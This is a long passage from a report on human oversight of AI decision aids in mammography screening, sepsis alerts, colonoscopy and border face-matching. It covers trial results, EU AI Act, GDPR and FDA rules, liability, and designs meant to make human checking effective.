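Radiologists also overruled some low scores. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, they recalled 259 and found 6 cancers, or about 42 false alarms for each cancer. Some of these women had reported symptoms, which the program could not consider. The figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed in this group.

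Lång and colleagues tried to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. This works as long as the scores are good, and the researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely on them too much. Hernström's team suggests that growing trust may partly explain why the gain in detection rose from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full trial. The same trust would make a wrongly low score more dangerous.

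### The German study

PRAIM covered many more women but did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI for each one. If either radiologist found a mammogram suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague before any recall. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

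The AI could influence a radiologist in two ways. It tagged more than half of all mammograms "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. For the 1.5% of mammograms it classified as highly suspicious, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged such a mammogram unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to keep or change the decision. Eisemann and colleagues call this the "safety net". The AI could not clear or recall anyone by itself.

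After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls. Some radiologists had read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom. This put more of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers learned of the habit during the study and changed their analysis plan. Their checks found no sign of remaining bias, but such checks give less assurance than random assignment would.

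The safety net reversed the usual roles by having the machine check a decision the radiologist had already made. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have spotted some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up can show how often those rejections were correct.

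The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Screening found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this tag in the AI group, compared with 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The shortfall of 16 is consistent with the tag making radiologists less watchful, as in the laboratory. But the numbers are small, the groups were not randomized, and some radiologists in the comparison group had probably seen the tags in the worklist. Even if the shortfall is real, it is much smaller than the 204 cancers found after a warning.

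### Where the saved time went

The 44% reduction in MASAI is in the number of readings; the researchers did not measure time. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in the full trial would have taken about 970 hours, enough to spend an extra 15 minutes on each of the 3,800 mammograms with the highest score. In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said that AI could let radiologists "focus on other clinical tasks", but the trial papers do not report what the radiologists did with the time saved.

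PRAIM measured reading times only when radiologists used AI. The median was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety-net warning. This is consistent with radiologists moving time from easy cases to hard ones. However, they probably read easy images faster without AI too, and the 99 seconds include time spent responding to the warning.

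Sánchez describes a randomised trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked brain arteries on CT scans and alerted the team. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner when the software was in use. The trial was not designed to show whether patients recovered better.

### Images that no doctor reads

A screening programme could let AI alone clear low-risk mammograms if radiologists find almost nothing in them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal" in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

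A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a similar arrangement with 31,301 women, publishing the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Each woman's mammogram went through two parallel processes. In one, two radiologists read it in the standard way. In the other, AI cleared the low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, too much to pass the researchers' test. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, so the extra recalls were not simply wasted.

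Every woman in the trial also had the standard reading, so nobody depended on AI alone. In routine use, radiologists would no longer see the mammograms that AI cleared, so they could not notice if it began to clear the wrong ones. This could easily happen when a hospital first installs the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, found that images in live use differed enough from earlier ones that researchers had to reset the threshold.

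*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists with AI. The Spanish trial came later, but it tested a narrower change, in which radiologists still read about a third of the mammograms.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, reports that AI could handle over 40% of chest X-rays on its own in studies of ordinary patient populations. The AI's average sensitivity was 97.8%, so it would wrongly clear about two of every 100 X-rays that showed disease. Radiologists might miss more, since the review puts their sensitivity between 53.6% and 95.5%, but those figures come from different studies.

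Some systems already work without a specialist's check. Sánchez cites a trial of software that detects diabetic eye disease by itself. Among 900 people with diabetes, it found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease.

### Sepsis alerts

Software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a much worse record. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

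These rates and the software's 17% false alarm rate among patients without sepsis imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The software would alert staff to 22 of them, miss the other 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. Staff who see about seven false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alerts without looking at the patient, a habit known as alert fatigue.

The test measured only the software's accuracy, so it can't show how many alerts staff dismissed. As with passenger-record hits, a dismissal rate alone would reveal little, because doctors who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 88% of them and doctors who ignored the software would dismiss them all. Doctors who ignored it would fail to treat 22 patients per 1,000, unless they recognised the sepsis some other way. Ignoring every alert would be better than following up every alert only if a missed case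 of sepsis were less than about seven times as bad as a needless check.

Alerts can be useful even when false alarms are frequent. In PRAIM, only 9% of the warnings that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists accepted almost half of the warnings. These appeared on fewer than 1 in 100 mammograms, and the radiologist could check the marked spot immediately. By contrast, the sepsis software would have flagged about 18 in 100 patients, and checking an alert may require an examination and blood tests.

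Hospital staff also could not easily tell how poor the software was. Sánchez points out that they see alerts for one patient at a time, which does not show how the model performs across a whole hospital.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks suspected growths on the live video. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which this raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. But a doctor who regularly works with AI might gradually become worse at working without it.

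In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had already performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

This is before-and-after evidence, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Sánchez lists seasonal changes, longer-term trends and differences between the patients in the two periods as possible causes. The published confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, matches the result of treating all 1,443 procedures as independent. If some of the 19 doctors changed much more than others, the true uncertainty is larger.

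Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software's help, rather than because they had lost skill. If so, a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore their performance. A lasting loss of skill would be more serious for human checking, because the longer doctors used the software, the less able they would be to find what it misses.

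*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) treats a drop in detection after AI use as part of a wider pattern. It is an editorial that relies on a 2026 review by Heudel and colleagues, so it does not replicate the Polish result. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how well both groups performed without it.

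## What does the law require of human checking?

European law requires organisations to let people overrule certain AI systems, but it sets no minimum time for a check and no minimum share of errors that checkers must catch. The main rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, does not yet apply at any border post or hospital. When it does, it may not cover the most common recommendation at a passport desk, the match between a face and a passport photograph. Data protection law already applies, and what it requires depends on whether the person checking had any real influence on the decision. Under American medical law, software can be entirely exempt from regulation if a doctor can review the reasons for its advice.

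### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or border agency.

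The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The clause on automation bias requires only that staff be aware of it, and nobody has to show that staff resist wrong output. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice still misled many of the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The power to override is similarly limited, because an officer with 12 seconds per traveller may be free to reject a recommendation but have no time to find a reason to.

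A regulator could still interpret the article as requiring enough time for checking, since it is hard to argue that staff with two seconds to judge each alert can "effectively" oversee the system in its real context of use. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include enough time, but the Act doesn't say so.

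The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed a more general training duty in the AI Act. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from their faces or other bodily features without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An agency that applied "separately" strictly would hide the first officer's answer from the second, which the British procedures at Holyhead do not do.

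This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from law, so an agency can't exempt itself merely because it is short of staff. But a government can try to legislate for an exemption to avoid paying for a second officer.

### Does a passport check count as high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses outside ordinary product regulation. Its entry on remote biometric identification, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. On this basis, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that an e-gate that compares a traveller's face with the image on the passport chip is not remote identification unless it also searches for the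 face in a criminal database.

A separate entry covers migration and border control. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of what that entry does and does not cover. Together, the two documents suggest the following classification.

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Comparison of a face with the passport chip | Not as remote identification; less clear under the border entry |
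| The same comparison plus a search of a criminal database | Yes, according to the draft |
| Live facial recognition at a crossing point | Yes |
| Check of a travel document for forgery or morphing at the border | No |
| Morph detection while examining a visa application | Yes |
| Risk score used to send a traveller to the second line | Yes |
| Credibility indicator during a second-line interview | Yes |

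The first row is uncertain because the border entry covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people and excludes only the verification of travel documents. Comparing a face with a passport verifies the person as well as the document. The draft guidelines describe verification as one use of biometric recognition, which suggests that a face match could count as "recognising" someone. Elsewhere, the draft says that biometric verification is not high-risk, but it cites only the entry on remote identification. A provider will probably rely on that statement, although it leaves the meaning of the border entry unsettled.

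The draft's treatment of the criminal database is also hard to reconcile with its other examples. Under the draft, a watchlist check at the entrance to a fenced event is not remote if visitors know about it and deliberately stand in front of the scanner. Travellers at an e-gate also stand in front of a scanner. One possible difference is that they knowingly take part in the passport comparison but not in the criminal search. If so, a clear sign telling travellers about the search might change its legal category and remove the need for two people to confirm a match.

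The law treats verification leniently on the grounds that it affects fundamental rights less than scanning crowds does. A Verfassungsblog post argues that verification can also discriminate. Even rare errors can affect many people. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, cites an estimate that the Entry/Exit System will record about 300 million border crossings a year, and warns that its error rate will never be zero. If one crossing in 1,000 produced a wrong biometric result, that would be 300,000 errors a year.

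Providers of risk scores will find it harder to avoid the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task", but under the European Commission's draft, risk scores would not qualify. The draft says that a system plays a decisive role if it gives a specific recommendation on the case, even though a human makes the final decision. A system that retrieves the relevant rules for an official may still be preparatory.

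### The new deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, including those for migration and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
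| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Most software that reads medical images will fall under the 2028 date, but the 2027 date applies to systems that triage emergency patients, because Annex III lists them. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose safety laws already give equal protection, so the final duties for medical devices may change.

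The last row comes from a separate provision that the Omnibus did not change. It covers the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, among others. eu-LISA (2024) sets out its cut-off date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the 2030 deadline still stands. If ETIAS opens in spring 2027, as Warsaw reportedly expects, any AI in it by then will have until the end of 2030 to comply. If the launch slips past 2 August, AI components that enter service with it will lose that extension. The databases that will affect many decisions about visitors to Europe could therefore be the last to come under Article 14.

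### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

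A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The person checking the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying a machine's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement.

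The EDPS takes a similar view as a matter of good practice, treating a decision as in effect automated if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, organisations should presume the system is acting on its own and supervise it accordingly. It would be difficult to prove that an official had deferred to the machine in a particular case, because the signature may look the same whether or not the official checked carefully.

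In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

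The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. A similar gap could arise where one public body scores a traveller and another acts on the score. But the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. Sending a traveller to a longer check may not affect them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, whereas refusing entry surely does. Police use of passenger records falls under separate law, under which the Court had already required individual human review in C-817/19.

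In medicine, Article 22 matters most for images that no doctor reads. If software alone clears a woman's mammogram, a wrong result could delay her cancer treatment. A screening programme that worked this way would probably need her explicit consent or a specific law, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions because the decision uses health data. Article 22 normally does not apply if a radiologist reads the image with the software's help.

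Organisations have an incentive to add a human checker, because a decision over which a person has real influence falls outside Article 22, and the people affected lose the right to demand human intervention. That makes sense if the person checks well, but if they have formal influence and catch few errors, the traveller or patient loses a legal protection and gains little. Article 86 of the AI Act partly makes up for this by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain significant decisions, even when a human made them. It covers most systems listed in Annex III, so it would not help a traveller whose face was matched by a system outside that list.

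### The American test for medical software

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not need to review that software. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information rather than analyse images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

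Software that marks mammograms or brain scans is a device because it analyses images, regardless of how well a radiologist can check its output. The test of independent review matters more for software that works from a patient's written record, including some language models.

The FDA's September 2022 guidance interpreted the exclusion narrowly. Software generally did not qualify if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it supported a time-critical decision. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that people rely too much on a single answer and that the danger grows in an emergency because they have no time to consider other information. An alert for sepsis or stroke therefore counted as a device. The experiments on time pressure only partly support this reasoning, since the effect seemed to depend on whether people saw the advice before forming their own view.

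Under the January 2026 revision of its guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. Time still matters, because a doctor who has to act at once may be unable to review the basis for the advice. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes how the FDA expects to apply the law.

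The American test therefore reduces regulation of software when a human could check its advice, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to its rules on the system. The American approach spares companies a long review for simple tools whose reasoning a doctor can follow. It is riskier for persuasive advice, because doctors can miss errors even in reasoning they can read.

### Oversight as a shield for the machine

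Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they gave people tasks that evidence indicates they perform badly. A government can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

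Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the blamed person shields the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation. A border officer who waves through a false match could similarly be held responsible for an error that the queue and the screen made hard to notice.

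The AI Act could add to this pressure. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely people followed their oversight instructions. Instructions to check every output carefully would look good in an investigation even if the queue moved too fast for anyone to follow them. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

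Defenders reply that a duty to oversee gives people someone to hold to account. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies this as one of the main claims linking oversight to fairness. Under EU border law, a refusal of entry must state its reasons, and the traveller can appeal. FRA also points to rights to see and correct data in the Entry/Exit System and to seek redress. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and for remote biometric identification these must identify the people who verified each result. An auditor could use the logs to discover that one officer was recorded as verifying hundreds of matches in an hour.

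However, appeals will reveal false alarms but almost no misses, because an impostor whom an officer admits has no reason to complain. Logs have a similar weakness unless someone later determines which recommendations were right. Green's demand for evidence before adoption would address this, and people could still keep the right to appeal.

### Who pays when the doctor gets it wrong?

In a malpractice case, American courts ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, 2019) considers software that recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who follows the recommendation may be liable if it is wrong and the patient is harmed. A doctor who gives the usual dose will probably not be liable, even if the recommendation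 was right and the patient does worse as a result. The law thus encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, so its advice is wasted when it is better than standard care.

That could change as AI becomes part of ordinary practice, since a competent doctor might then be expected to take its warnings seriously. Radiologists already have reason to worry about rejecting them. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist missed something the AI had found than when the AI missed it too. Some readers in the aneurysm study had the same worry. A stored AI mark on a tumour the doctor missed is powerful evidence in court, while a needless follow-up scan seldom leads to a lawsuit. Fear of liability can therefore push doctors to accept the software's alarms.

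European law will make it easier to sue the manufacturer. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. The patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error. The patient must still show that the software was defective, and one wrong reading may not be enough, because even good software makes mistakes. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

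## Which arrangements make human checking work better?

The law requires organisations to make human oversight effective but leaves the method to them. Researchers have proposed several arrangements and tested most of them in laboratories or by recombining old data, but rarely with officers or doctors who had people waiting. To improve accuracy, an arrangement must correct more errors than it introduces in the time the checker has.

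### Deciding first

The simplest change is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own. For example, a border officer would press "same" or "different" before the software's answer appeared. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts habitual thinking and makes people reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative.

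In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions with AI advice, one of which delayed the advice. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. *AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites a later experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. In that experiment, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

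Deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation can also make people reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments in which people who decided first accepted fewer recommendations, both right and wrong. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, and deciding first raises the share of its errors that officers catch from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of its correct recommendations that they override from 5% to 8%. In 1,000 cases, officers would correct 10 more errors and introduce 28 or 29 new ones. That would be worthwhile only if the extra errors they caught were, on average, about three times as serious as the ones they introduced.

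At a passport desk, making officers answer before they see the machine's verdict should add little time, because they are supposed to compare the faces anyway. If it slows the queue a lot, officers were probably skipping the comparison. They could also defeat the step by pressing "same" every time to make the verdict appear. In the alien-medicine game, answering first reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but Mastrianni and colleagues note that people took longer to reach similar accuracy. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision only in tasks that are not time-sensitive. Where there is time, the step also gives the organisation a record of who changed their answer after seeing the machine's, which helps it detect automation bias.

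### Evidence in place of a verdict

A screen could show how strong a match is, or what supports it, instead of the word "match". The EDPS recommends both confidence scores and a clear rationale, but people in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues were no more accurate with a score than with the verdict alone.

Evidence is more likely to help if a person can check it quickly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in 2023. As *AI Watchdog* reports, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. INTERPOL's reference cards could meet that condition, because the officer only has to compare a document with a picture of a genuine one. An explanation of a passenger's risk score probably wouldn't, since checking it would mean investigating the passenger.

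An explanation that is easy to read may still be hard to check. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases. Wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. Explanations also did not protect clinicians from the biased chest X-ray models described earlier.

Designers can leave out the AI's recommendation and show only supporting information. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned from seeing only the AI's explanations, but not from seeing its recommendation after they had decided. Showing only explanations could therefore help doctors keep their skills. It may help less with the immediate decision, since the trauma clinicians did not improve significantly with a summary alone. Emergency doctors in another study also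 doubted that they would have time to study the medical literature a system offered as evidence.

### Leaving the clear cases to the machine

If software settled four out of five cases without human review, the same staff could spend five times as long on each remaining case, raising an average of 12 seconds to a minute.

Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, tested this idea on morphed, retouched and face-swapped photographs. Their 787 participants took one or both of two tests, each with 60 pairs of images. For each pair, they saw a suspect photograph beside a trusted one for 15 seconds, then had up to 90 seconds to answer and rate their confidence.

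In the first test, where half the suspect photographs were manipulated, people were right 65.5% of the time and the algorithm 75.0%. Averaging the human and algorithm scores for every photograph was right 68.1% of the time, worse than the algorithm alone. Accuracy rose to 79.1% when the researchers used the human score only if the algorithm's score fell within an uncertain band, which they set so that people would judge about a fifth of the photographs.

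The band covered only the algorithm's weaker alarms, so people could clear a photograph it had flagged but could not catch a fake it had missed. On its own, the algorithm accepted 18 of the 30 genuine photographs and 3 of the 30 manipulated ones. With human help, the averages were 22.6 and 5.2. Accuracy improved because about two more genuine photographs got through for every additional fake. In the second test, with 45 genuine photographs and 15 fakes, the result was better, with about 3 more genuine photographs and 0.3 more fakes accepted. In both tests, human help reduced false alarms but did not improve security. Ibsen and colleagues also tried extending the band to photographs that the algorithm scored as genuine, but accuracy did not improve.

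The researchers combined the scores after the test, so no participant knew the algorithm's result. An officer at a real desk would know that a photograph had arrived because of a weak alarm, and might dismiss it for that reason. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) proposes a stricter rule for ordinary face matching. The rule uses the human answer only when the machine's confidence is low and the person's is both high and clearly above the machine's.

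#### Learning which cases to hand over

A program can also learn from past cases when to use a person's answer, an approach called learning to defer. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. For each possible finding, such as a fracture, their program chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI help. It reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. Using any one of the three options every time gave about 92%. When the program could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, it was no more accurate than using a single option every time.

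No radiologist worked with this program. The researchers pooled the answers of up to ten radiologists into one composite reader and calculated the results afterwards, with no deadline. The best version did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it had apparently learned which reader was better at which finding rather than which X-rays were difficult. If the 38.2% refers to questions, a radiologist would get an average of about five of the 14 questions on each X-ray, and might still have to open nearly every X-ray.

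*Man vs Machine* (2026), by the EINSTEIN Consortium, an EU-funded border research project, also recommends sending uncertain cases to people, on the grounds that an algorithm's highly confident verdicts can be trusted. But officers would then never see a confident mistake, such as wrongly declaring a "match" for a convincing morph. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will recognise an unusual case and hand it to a person.

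### Two readers

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the "four-eyes principle", which involves two people in each decision, for critical decisions. One person can review the other's decision, or both can decide at the same time without seeing each other's answer. It considers review suitable when there is time to deliberate and parallel decisions better for fast work. Deciding in parallel uses twice as much staff time as having one person decide, but it need not double the wait.

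The benefit also depends on what happens when the two checkers disagree. In this example, the officer from the break-even table, who catches 40% of wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of right ones, works with an equally good colleague who judges independently. The machine is again right in 923 cases out of 1,000.

| Who can overturn the machine | Wrong recommendations caught | Right ones overturned | Net change in correct decisions |
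|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 40% | 5% | −15 |
| Either of two officers | 64% | 9.75% | −41 |
| Two officers, only if both agree | 16% | 0.25% | +10 |

Requiring both officers to agree before questioning a "match" is best for accuracy. But if admitting an impostor is ten times as bad as delaying an honest traveller, letting either officer question it is better. Both calculations assume that the officers judge independently. If the second officer always copies the first, the agency pays for two officers and gets the same results as in the first row.

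Two readers can also combine their judgements by averaging their ratings, without discussing the case. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) examined when this works, using the answers of 73 people, including students and forensic face examiners, who had seen each pair of faces for 30 seconds. The measure was the chance that a genuine pair gets a higher "same person" rating than a mismatched pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine scored 0.947.

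Averaging worked only for partners of similar ability. People who scored somewhat below the machine could still improve on its score, but those more than about 0.09 behind usually made the result worse. When the researchers paired everyone with the machine, about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the machine alone. In a second test with 184 people, pairing everyone gave an average score of 0.944, below the machine's own 0.958. Pairing only the people who were close enough to the machine in ability, and using the machine's answer alone for the rest, gave 0.975.

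These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the cut-off and to judge the result. The first test also used a face recognition network from 2015. With a more accurate machine, fewer officers would be close enough to its accuracy to help.

Human pairs followed the same rule. In the second test, randomly chosen pairs averaged 0.874 and the best possible set of pairs averaged 0.961, so an agency that assigns two officers to each case should consider how it pairs them. Phillips and colleagues cite a similar result from 140 doctors and more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, where combining independent judgements beat the best doctor only if the doctors were about equally accurate.

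*Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection* (Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues, 2022) combined the answers of up to seven people about manipulated photographs. The combined answers were highly accurate even though individuals did only moderately well, and giving confident answers more weight worked best. Few passport desks could spare seven officers, but an office that issues passports might be able to use this method for suspicious photographs.

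### Choosing and training the people

Agencies could also choose officers who are good at comparing faces. Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018) note in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* that an officer with over 20 years in the job had the lowest score among the Sydney passport officers on a standard test, below 60%. One of the least experienced officers had the highest score, 95%.

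The agency would need to test people, because most are poor judges of their own ability. In Ibsen's study, the top 5% on the first test scored 74.3% on the second, compared with 65.7% for everyone who took both. The 5% who rated their own skill most highly scored 69.5%.

One quick test isn't enough to identify people who are good at matching faces, since some people do well one day and badly the next. Lander and colleagues describe seven people with extraordinary face recognition ability. Three beat a control group on one matching test and five beat it on another, but only two beat it on both. It is also unclear how well any laboratory test predicts performance at a passport desk.

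Training has helped less. Feedback after each answer can improve accuracy and help prevent a decline during long sessions, but the studies were often short. A programme lasting several days produced a gain of about 5%, but this did not carry over to new faces, and officers have never seen most travellers before. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* cites an experiment in which people who received tips made fewer errors on morphs but wrongly rejected many genuine photographs, so the tips may mainly have made them more suspicious.

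The benefit of training is clearer for airport baggage screeners than for officers who check faces. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need regular computer-based training to detect threats well. Many objects look quite different in an X-ray, so screeners have something specific to learn, whereas officers have been looking at faces all their lives.

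The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, because experiencing failures can reduce automation bias. It also recommends telling staff how to respond to common ones. Such training adds no time to each case, but the Pakistani trial suggests that trained people will still sometimes follow wrong advice.

### A second desk with more time

There may be too few exceptional officers to staff every booth, but they could work at a second desk. Border agencies already send travellers they have doubts about to a second line, and a doctor can set aside a difficult scan for a colleague. There seems to be no published trial comparing the errors caught with and without such a desk, so the case for it rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

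Sending 2% of travellers to a second desk for a 10-minute check would take as much staff time as giving every traveller 12 more seconds at the booth. Officers at the second desk would have time to interview the traveller or call another office. Reviewers of passenger records work under similar conditions, away from the queue, and they reject most of the software's hits.

But an officer has to notice a reason for doubt before referring a traveller for a second check. An officer who believes a false "match" will not refer the impostor, and one who worries about the queue may refer too few people. The officer who receives the traveller may also defer to the suspicion that prompted the referral.

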